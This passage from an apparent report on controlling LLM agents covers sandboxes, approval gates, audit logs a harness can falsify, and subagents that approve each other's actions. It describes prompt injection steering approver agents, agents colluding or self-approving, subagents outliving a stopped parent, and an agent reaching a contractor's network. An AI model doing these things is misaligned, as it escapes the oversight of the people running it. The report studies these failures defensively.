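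The sandbox is a form of least privilege, and its limits apply no matter who approved the program. Jing added it last, so the table counts only the attacks it stopped after the gate had missed them. It might have stopped many of the others too. In a separate test, Jing ran 88 of the attack commands with the real sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off, which also removed the sandbox's own approval step, changed 45 results from refused to executed and none from executed to refused. If a company built the four roles without a sandbox, nearly a third of the benchmark's attacks would still work.

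The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect (7.6%). The rates are almost the same, but the simulation had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. Three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and only one clearly got outside it. Leftover files from the test made the fifth result unclear.

The final version was less impressive against dangerous operations in general, with a false-allow rate of 23.0% compared with 31.1% for the simple gate. Both rates include operations that the gate would have referred to a person, because Jing counted requests for confirmation as granted.

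All six refusals of legitimate work came from the sandbox. The gate allowed work in the workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder, so some approved tasks could not run. Giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries would make such refusals less confusing and might prevent some of them. Jing first counted 11 refusals, but five were of tasks that only read files, which the simulation had misclassified as writing tasks.

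### A log that someone else can check

In the main benchmark, which ran one case at a time, the full system logged every step. When several processes wrote to the log at once, as a team of agents would, records disappeared without warning. The loss was 9.66% with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Jing added a lock that makes the writers take turns, which reduced the loss to zero but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines silently, so counting them required a separate check.

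Even a log with no lost records can be false. Logs are commonly protected with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that a later edit breaks the chain. The chain cannot stop the original writer from recording something untrue. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a coding agent's harness, the software that calls the tools and writes the record. The harness was made to omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed verification in all 28. Someone with enough access can also rewrite the entire chain, and an auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain with a hash stored elsewhere (*aiAuthZ*, 2026).

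Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, the harness alone wrote the record. Careful reading of the record did not make up for the lack of a second writer. One language model noticed 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of clean ones. Another noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of clean ones.

The researchers then kept a second log, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs without any tampering.

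The accountant in the supplier payment also has a second record, the bank statement, which no employee writes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email with an attachment, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The mail system's log shows that the email was sent, but the server that issues approvals has no record of an approval for it.

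If the approval server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, an auditor would need a full list of the emails from a source the agent does not control and, for each email, an approval covering its recipient and attachment. Signing the agent's log cannot replace that list, because a signature does not show whether the log omits any emails.

Jing's agent cannot write to the log directly, which removes the easiest way to falsify it. But an action that bypassed the gate would not appear in the log, so an auditor would need another record, such as the operating system's log, to detect it.

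### Telling the agent to ask first

Many of these controls would be unnecessary if agents reliably asked before doing anything dangerous. Jing tested whether they do by instructing Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 of the benchmark's cases five times each. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to get past the rules.

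The main caveat is that Jing counted requests for confirmation as granted. This is reasonable for an agent that answers its own requests, but a human might have said no. GPT-6 Astra scored worst. It was scored as permitting every dangerous operation and every attempt to get past the rules, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its decisions. Its score shows that it never refused any of these operations or attempts outright, but is weak evidence of how often it would have acted without asking.

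Comparing the models with the full system's 7.7% also needs care, because the models had no sandbox. Without the sandbox, the role structure let through 30.8% of attacks, while the best of the three models, Claude Opus 5, let through 89.8% of a smaller sample. The gap is still large, though the difference in samples may explain some of it.

Instructions worked much better in *AgentPolicyForge*, a test by Amazon researchers. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 specific rules, such as a maximum transfer amount. In episodes designed to make it break a rule, the agent did so more than 98% of the time when it had not seen the rules, and 13–15% of the time when it had. It also turned down about 9% of legitimate requests. Their result is so much better than Jing's partly because they counted only violations that the agent carried out. Their rules also left less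 to interpretation than an instruction to seek approval for anything dangerous.

Vaguer rules helped less in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), where general company policies reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. The models lacked some of the facts they needed to apply those policies.

The same instruction can also affect two models differently. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) had models draft response plans for 200 real security incidents at a financial firm. Adding the policy to the instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break it much more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. A rule-based checker then removed 466 actions that lacked the required approval, and the plans still covered as many of the human analysts' tasks as before.

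### Rules or a model as the approver

A company can have another model approve each action, as some coding tools already do, instead of writing rules for a gate. This costs more and takes longer. Jing's gate makes no model calls, while the three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. The most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a rule-based decision took about 2 milliseconds, while a model call took about 1.6 seconds.

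A gate with fixed rules also always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances. Jing set the models to their least random setting and still found that each model's five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. If an agent can resubmit a refused request, it could keep doing so until the model approves it.

Rules, however, miss dangers that depend on purpose. A gate can check that a payment is below $5,000 and goes to a registered supplier, but an invoice for parts nobody ordered can meet both conditions. Yang (2026), in a later paper also called *AgentTrust*, gives the example of a request to read a stored password, which looks the same whether the aim is to fix a fault or steal the password. On a test set of mostly such cases, rules judged 48.1% of actions correctly, while four models each judged 83.6–85.2% correctly. Adding more rules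 raised their overall score to 56% but brought no improvement in three categories where purpose mattered most.

Models tend to make the opposite mistake and flag violations that did not occur. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judging whether agents had followed policy flagged 77% of 207 instances, while human reviewers flagged 20%. The model raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations. As Jing points out, wording that sounds like authorization can also sway a model, but it has no effect on fixed rules.

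Some policies require both software checks and judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Software can compare the dates in microseconds, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. Models sometimes get the simple part wrong. In *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into fixed gates, a model judge disagreed with the gate 77 times, and in 30 of those cases the judge was wrong about a clause that code could check. On two sets of policies written without attacks in mind, the fixed gates cut violations 26-fold and 4.5-fold.

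Yang combines the approaches by applying rules first and sending undecided cases to a model, whose warnings count only if it is confident. On 630 test actions, this reduced the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.1% to 0.9%, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. The confidence requirement seems to matter. An earlier version, which consulted a model about every action the rules had not blocked, raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0% on one test set.

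Moving approval to a separate model may achieve little by itself. In tests by Shang and colleagues, two general-purpose models and one specialized decision model acting as approvers let through 10–17% of the violations, close to the 13–15% for the agent that had the rules in its own instructions. A model they had trained for the job let through about 8%. The comparison is imperfect because the approvers judged proposals from an agent that had not seen the rules, while the agent with the rules could change its plans.

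Jing excluded collusion between agents from the study. A planner cannot collude with a gate that only applies fixed rules, but collusion becomes possible if the gate refers difficult requests to another agent. Jing quotes a warning from an industry analysis that people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other."

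## Copied and spawned agents: how many parties an action really needs

A clerk who needs a second signature has to find a colleague, but an LLM agent may be able to start another agent to give the approval. Many products let agents start subagents to handle parts of a task. If a subagent has the same permissions as the agent that started it, the pair may satisfy a rule that two different agents must approve a payment, even though no other party has reviewed the payment.

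Such copies are ordinary in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex starts subagents when the user asks for them, and they inherit the session's sandbox policy. By default, at most six agent threads can be open at once, and a subagent cannot start its own subagents. The user can define a narrower role, such as a reviewer that may only read files. But if the user loosens the permissions during a session, Codex applies the looser settings to new subagents too, even when the role's file has different defaults. To help the user follow the work, Codex can also display several instances of one role under nicknames such as Atlas, Delta and Echo, even though all three are the same reviewer.

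### Two approvals out of three

Suppose the manufacturer in the supplier payment example requires two of three approvers to agree to any payment above $5,000. If the approvers are managers, a dishonest clerk has to persuade two of them. Suppose the company then replaces the managers with three agents that run on the same model, read the same instruction file and work under one employee's account. That employee can add a line telling approvers to accept invoices from a particular supplier, and all three will probably approve. A prompt injection in the invoice could have the same effect without a dishonest employee, because all three agents read it. In either case, the log would list approvals from three different agents. Requiring five approvals out of seven would not help much, since extra copies are easy to make.

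Computer scientists call this kind of deception a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines networks that store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single dishonest computer can destroy it. The paper distinguishes an entity, an actual participant, from an identity, which is how a participant appears to the others. If one entity presents several identities, the network may put every copy of the file on the same machine.

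Douceur proved that participants cannot reliably prevent one party from posing as many by themselves. They can ask each newcomer to solve a computational puzzle within a time limit, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten newcomers. If they test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can pass as any number, because it can use the same computer for each test. Vouching also fails, because if a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for it, q dishonest members can admit as many invented newcomers as they like.

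Each false identity also lowers the number of dishonest entities that a network can tolerate. If each dishonest entity can pass as ten, a network that can tolerate a third of its identities being dishonest can tolerate only a thirtieth of its entities being so. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, the only remedy is a trusted authority that ties each identity to one entity.

A company that runs its own agents can be that authority, because it issues their credentials. But it has to decide what counts as one entity. If one employee controls two approvers, a certificate that they are separate processes may be accurate, but it doesn't make their approvals independent. The problem with vouching can also arise inside a company. If an agent that approves payments can appoint other approvers, an attacker who hijacks that agent can supply all the approvals.

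Douceur also warned that some systems rely on another mechanism to keep identities distinct, and that an unrelated change to that mechanism can remove the protection. A two-person rule in office software often relies on each employee having one account, so giving accounts to agents can remove the protection the rule provides.

### Counting the parties an action needs

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures how many parties, which it calls "principals" as other security papers do, an action really needs. It starts with a list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. For each outcome, it looks for the minimal groups, which are groups of parties that can bring about the outcome together but not if any member is missing. A party that only watches is therefore not part of a minimal group.

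Their example is a bank that wants to compensate a client. The outcome is the money reaching the client's account, so requesting and approving the payment are only steps towards it. The last row of the table applies another of their designs to the same bank.

| Design | Minimal groups | Parties needed | Authority of each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case handler has no payment access | None | Payment is impossible | 0 |
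| The case handler can pay directly | {handler} | 1 | 1 |
| The case handler requests and a payment reviewer approves | {handler, reviewer} | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two case handlers can each pay directly | {handler 1}, {handler 2} | 1 | 1 |

The last two designs each involve two parties, but only the one with a reviewer needs both. Chen and colleagues call adding a necessary party "authority separation" and adding a party that can bring about the outcome alone "authority replication."

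Three measures summarize a system over a list of N outcomes. Let R be the set of outcomes the system can bring about. For each outcome x, let m(x) be the size of the smallest minimal group, and let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal group that includes party p.

- System authority is the share of outcomes within reach: v = |R| / N.
- Authority separation is the average number of parties needed: m̄ = Σ m(x) / |R|, summed over the outcomes in R.
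- The authority of party p is a(p) = (1/N) × Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over all N outcomes. An outcome adds nothing if p is in no minimal group for it.

Because m(x) is a minimum, an approval step on the usual route adds nothing if the system permits another route without it.

The authority scores of different parties don't have to add up to 1. If the bank hires a second case handler who can pay directly, the first can still pay alone and keeps a score of 1. If it requires a reviewer instead, the handler's score falls to 1/2. A company can therefore check whether a new agent acts as a control by seeing whether the original agent's score has fallen.

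### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues measured 13 configurations of Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, including reading private files, granting access and deploying software. They defined each outcome by its result, so a deployment counts only if the running application changes. They studied the products' source code and carried out the operations in test environments, supplying the approvals themselves. The results therefore show whose agreement an action needs, but not how often that person or model would refuse.

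In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the user approves certain actions. In "Approve for me", a separate model called the Guardian does so. In both modes, 597 of the 599 outcomes are possible. The main agent can bring about 318 of them alone, and the other 279 need an approver as well. The average number of parties needed is:

(318 + 2 × 279) / 597 = 876 / 597 = 1.467

For the main agent's authority, each of the 318 outcomes counts fully, each of the 279 counts half, and the remaining two count as zero:

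(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764

The user in "Ask for approval" can only approve, so the user's authority is (279/2) / 599 = 0.233.

In Full Access mode, the agent can bring about all 599 outcomes alone. The mode adds only two outcomes, changing a password and activating a user group. Its larger effect is to concentrate existing authority in the agent, because 279 outcomes no longer need anyone's approval.

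| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | Need one party | Need two | Need three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
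| Gemini, Default + model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit + model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo + model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, Plan + model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

In OpenCode's Plan mode, an agent can bring about the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, and it needs no one's approval for any of them. Plan mode restricts the ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent can still change files through shell commands and delegate work to other agents. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, which leaves 76 outcomes within reach, so a company that relied on the name "Plan" would get very different protection from the two products.

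Gemini's other modes differ in how often the user must confirm an action. Turning on model review adds a reviewing model to nearly every route without changing which outcomes are possible. In Yolo mode, where the user must confirm almost nothing, model review lowers the main agent's authority from 0.916 to 0.468.

The average counts a model's approval the same as a person's. Yolo with model review scores 1.993, compared with 1.857 for Default without it, but Yolo requires a person's confirmation for only seven outcomes, while Default requires it for 473. The average alone can't show which configuration is safer.

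### More agents with the same authority

Subagents that inherit Codex's settings have the same authority score as the main agent, which is 0.764 in the two modes with approval and 1.000 in Full Access. The main agent's score stays the same no matter how many subagents it starts. In OpenCode, all four kinds of subagent match the main agent's score of 0.896, including Explore, whose only job is to look through the code.

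Some of Gemini's subagents have tighter limits. Without model review, its Investigator scores 0.115, because it can only read, and its CLI Help agent scores zero. Its Generalist, however, matches the main agent in every mode that has a shell.

Copying or spawning agents doesn't necessarily remove an approval requirement. A Codex subagent must send its requests to the same user or Guardian as the main agent, so the 279 outcomes still need two parties. But more agents can now do harm alone. If six agents read different documents and each independently has a 1% chance of obeying a planted instruction, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. An attacker who hijacks any of the six can do everything the main agent can do without approval.

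A reviewer may also be able to act alone. Codex's Guardian can bring about 134 outcomes by itself, 104 of which involve only reading information. Its authority is therefore (134 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.457, about twice the user's. The main agent could already bring about all 134 alone, so the Guardian's powers don't reduce the number of parties needed, but they give an attacker a reason to target the reviewer.

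### What a count of two can hide

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count each reviewer as a separate party, even if it is careless or depends on others. They also cite Anthropic's observation that people accept most permission prompts. They weight every outcome equally, so setting the color of terminal text counts as much as deleting a directory tree. If they missed a permitted route to an outcome, that outcome may need fewer parties than they reported.

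Copied agents also complicate the measure. It counts a newly started agent as a new party, even if its permissions are identical to its parent's, and normally treats starting the agent as preparation. If an agent can request a payment, start an approver and have it approve the request, the payment still counts as needing two parties. A rule requiring two of three approvers also counts as needing two, even when one employee controls all three. Counting the people in control instead would give one in that case.

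AuthorityLens is good at finding approvals that a system doesn't really require, but it can't show whether the approvers judge independently. Copies of an agent may make the same mistakes even when nobody manipulates them.

### Whose approval should count

A company can't apply rules about approvers unless it can tell its agents apart. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls for each agent to have its own identity with limited permissions, and for the system to record and limit every delegation. A service account shared by several agents does not meet this standard. It also calls for records that let an investigator find every later result, across all agents, that depended on an improper access.

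Separate identities alone do not prevent self-approval. In *ContextNest* (2026), a system that controls which documents agents may rely on, authors may not publish their own document versions, whatever their rank. The system enforces this rule in the programming interface used to change a document's status, so altering the screen display doesn't bypass it. But the rule only compares identities, so if an author could start a second agent with its own identity and publishing rights, that agent would pass the check.

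The older literature already has a remedy for people with two accounts or a brother in the office, which is to treat connected identities as one party. For agents, the important connections are the operator (the person an agent works for), the parent agent that started it, and the model it runs on. Nash and Poland's label, which records who performed each step on an invoice, could include all three:

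| Step | Agent | Operator | Started by | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the invoice | Agent 14 | Clerk | Clerk | A |
| Approval attempt 1 | Agent 15 | Clerk | Agent 14 | A |
| Approval attempt 2 | Agent 22 | Manager | Workflow software | A |
| Approval attempt 3 | Agent 31 | Manager | Workflow software | B |

A rule that requires only a different agent would accept all three attempts. A rule that compares operators or parents would reject agent 15. Only a rule that also compares models would reject agent 22.

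GitHub, the code-hosting service, in effect treats its Copilot agent's work as the work of the agent's operator. Programmers on GitHub propose changes in pull requests, and a project can require other people to approve them. When Copilot writes the change, the person who asked for it may review it. But according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve.

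Copilot can also be the reviewer. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the required number of approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Neither announcement specifies whether Copilot's approval counts when Copilot also wrote the change. If it does count, a project that requires one approval could accept code that no person has read.

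The author of a change can also influence the Copilot reviewer, because Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the version that contains the proposed changes. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before adopting them, but it also lets an author rewrite the instructions in the same pull request that Copilot will review. A project that counts Copilot's approvals should probably require a person to approve any change to those instructions.

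Rules about parent agents should also limit what an agent can pass on. In *L3M*, an agent can grant permissions to agents it starts but never to itself, and only a human can give certain approvals. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes giving subagents a reduced set of permissions that they cannot widen and that expire with the task. A major or irreversible change would also need a second approval from a different reviewer, a fixed check or a human. Zhu has tried the design only in a prototype with small tests.

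*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, also recommends narrowing authority at each delegation and requiring new authorization for each privileged action. It warns that subagents can keep running after someone stops their parent. An emergency stop therefore has to cover every agent the parent started, which is another reason to record each agent's parent.

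Lawyers face a similar counting problem. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that the home network has been using nearby networks, including a defense contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or 18.

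Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which tells apart agents that have stable goals of their own. Thin identity is enough to detect that two approvals came from one operator. Thick identity matters more for penalizing the agent itself, which is difficult when the agent can be copied.

### What copying makes easier

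Copying can also solve staffing problems, such as the lunchtime shortages that Nash and Poland saw. If every available agent has already handled an invoice, the workflow software can start a new agent that has never seen it. The software should do this itself, so that the agent under review can't choose or instruct its reviewer.

Rotation becomes easier for the same reason. Clark and Wilson's idea of assigning staff at random requires a human organization to train enough people for each job, but an agent system can start a new approver for every invoice. The new approver remembers no earlier dealings with the supplier unless the company gives it notes about them. This disrupts collusion that depends on one agent's context, although a new copy may accept the same improper offer as the last one.

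A system can also restart an agent without what it has just read. Zhu's design keeps the state of the work in logs and stored files, so another agent can take over when one fails. If an agent becomes confused or reads a planted instruction, the system discards its context and starts a new agent from the last accepted checkpoint, with evidence of the error and a narrower task. After repeated failures, the system escalates the problem instead of restarting again. This limit is necessary because a fault in the model or in a stored document will affect the replacement too. The files also need backups, because a log entry can identify a deleted file but can't recreate it.

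Perhaps the most useful advantage for an auditor is being able to rerun a case. The auditor can give an identical copy of an agent exactly the context the original had, without revealing what the original decided. A manager who reconsiders an invoice, by contrast, remembers her first decision and may want to defend it.

Suppose an approver agent accepted a $48,000 invoice that contained the line "The director has already agreed to this." The auditor could run the case 20 times with that line and 20 times without it, using simulated tools so that no money moves. If 19 copies approve with the line and 3 approve without it, the line probably influenced the original decision. A single rerun would be weak evidence, because the models in Jing's tests often gave different answers to the same case. To run this test, the company also needs access to the same version of the model and a complete record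 of the original context.

Reruns can also expose leaks that no single run reveals. The scheduling assistant, for example, chose a meeting time that depended on a confidential appointment. A tester can detect this leak by rerunning the assistant with only the appointment changed and checking whether it offers a different time.

If all 20 copies approve an invoice, the auditor knows the decision is consistent but still needs a delivery note or other independent evidence that the parts arrived.

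## Using one model to check another: shared weights and correlated errors

A second approval is most useful when the checker and the maker make different mistakes, but two agents with shared weights will often make the same ones. A company can use a different model as the checker, though this helps only to the extent that the two models' errors differ. Several researchers have measured how much they do.

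### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose one agent enters invoices and another checks them, and each would get a share p of the invoices wrong if it did the work alone. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same invoices. The share of invoices on which both err is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term, p², is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the covariance, which equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Here each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the covariance is r·p(1 − p). With p = 10%, the formula gives these results:

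| Correlation r | Invoices on which both err | Maker's errors that the checker misses | Invoices the checker wrongly questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0% |

This assumes that the checker misses an error exactly when it would have made the same one. Checking can be easier than this implies, because an agent that might have typed the wrong amount can still notice that the invoice and the order don't match. It can also be harder, because a checker may accept a plausible wrong figure already on the page even if it would have worked out the right one alone.

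The last column shows why a lack of disputes is poor evidence of good work. At r = 1, the agents agree on every invoice and the log shows no disputes, although one invoice in ten is wrong.

Accuracy can matter more than independence. If two agents each err on 5% of invoices and their errors coincide completely, 5% of invoices get through with errors, compared with 5.5% for two agents that each err on 10% with a correlation of 0.5. A company that replaces a good checker with a much weaker one just to use a different model may therefore end up with more errors.

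### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers who build safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of that assumption.

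Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested version.

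Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Programs written at different universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all the same tests, so it would have been useless as a check on the first. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case.

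Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Another possibility was that compilers and testing catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The same could happen with agents if a company tests each one separately and fixes only the mistakes those tests reveal.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. They said that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

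Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started to experiment with many versions written to one specification. If a single model writes them all, the versions may well share more faults than the students' programs did.

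### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
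|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages are not the r in the formula, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. They matter for checks that compare two answers. If two agents work out an invoice total separately and get different wrong totals, the mismatch reveals a problem. If both agents are wrong on the same 5.5% of invoices and give the same wrong total on 60% of those, 3.3% of all invoices are wrong with no mismatch to reveal it. A checker that can only approve or reject also gives no such warning when it is wrong about a false invoice, because its only possible error is to approve it.

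Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did models with the same basic architecture. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option may be nearly right and good models may tend to prefer it. The newest dated model in the HELM data is from October 2024. If the trend with accuracy has continued since then, current models' errors overlap more, but these data cannot show whether it has.

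The researchers also used the strongest model from each company to mark the other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. An organization that upgrades its maker model but keeps an old checker could therefore see the checker reject more good work.

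Adding more checkers runs into the same limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. If every pair of answers has errors with correlation ρ, then N answers are worth this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation (ρ) of 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators. For answers from different models, ρ was 0.591, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimators. Combining the estimates of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

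Three rounds of debate made the answers within a team 93% less spread out but left their shared error unchanged. Mixed teams of five models did 6.6% better than single-model teams of the same models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models were fairly small and were estimating quantities of very different sizes, so the figures may not apply to approving payments. The results still suggest that a maker and a checker can reach agreement through discussion without becoming more accurate.

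### A new conversation or a new model

An agent reviewing another's work may go wrong because it has the same weights or because it has read the same conversation. Fresh-context review removes the second problem by giving the model the finished work in a new conversation. Cross-model review gives the work to a different model. Song compared the two methods in an experiment reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026).

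Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each of the 30 items, 150 in all, such as a wrong fact or an internal contradiction. Song tested ten review methods, using each three times on every item, for a total of 900 reviews. Some reviewers also received the original request for the work.

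| Reviewer | Has the original request | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Same model, asked again in that conversation | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |
| Same model, new conversation | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Same model, new conversation | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
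| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages before it, so a reviewer cannot score well just by reporting everything. Song compared the other methods with fresh-context review without the request, which scored 28.6. Only asking the same model to look again in the same conversation differed significantly from it, and that did worse. Telling an agent to double-check its work is therefore a poor substitute for a second reviewer.

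Starting a new conversation for the review had little effect, with a score of 28.6 against 27.1. An earlier report by Song found a clearer benefit, but it tested only the first of three runs. The best outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, scored higher than review in a new conversation, but that difference was not significant either. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than the model that wrote the work.

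The clearest benefit came from combining a fresh-context review with a GPT-5.4 review. In the first run, the fresh-context review found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). That was the best mixed pair from several runs, but even the worst found 44.7%, while the best pair of fresh-context reviews found 64 errors (42.7%).

GPT-5.4 was also the strongest reviewer, so the gain may have come from its ability rather than from using a different model. On the 29 items where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which is not a significant difference. To separate the two explanations, someone would also have to test Claude as a reviewer of work written by GPT-5.4.

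Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if the two reviewers' misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31, so using a different model gave a partly independent check in this run. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors caught only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The results also varied by type of work. On code, fresh-context review by the original model scored highest, at 40.7 against 37.2 for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, all six cross-model methods beat all four same-model methods. Song suggests that a model may understand its own code better than another model does, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

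Outside reviewers also raised some false alarms. About 9% of these seemed to come from gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge, and most of those were claims that some feature or tool did not exist. A company could see similar mistakes if its checker has no information about a new product on an invoice.

Song's main comparison may exaggerate the advantage of adding GPT-5.4, because the program that matched reviewers' comments to the planted errors may have missed some of what the original model found. The program relied partly on comparing words with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 fresh-context reviews in the first run were in English. Song also excluded one run of same-conversation reviews because its records might not have been genuine model output, and could not verify the remaining same-model records.

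### A different family with the same errors

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues found much less benefit from changing models. They gave several models 300 factual claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. A model acting as judge decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

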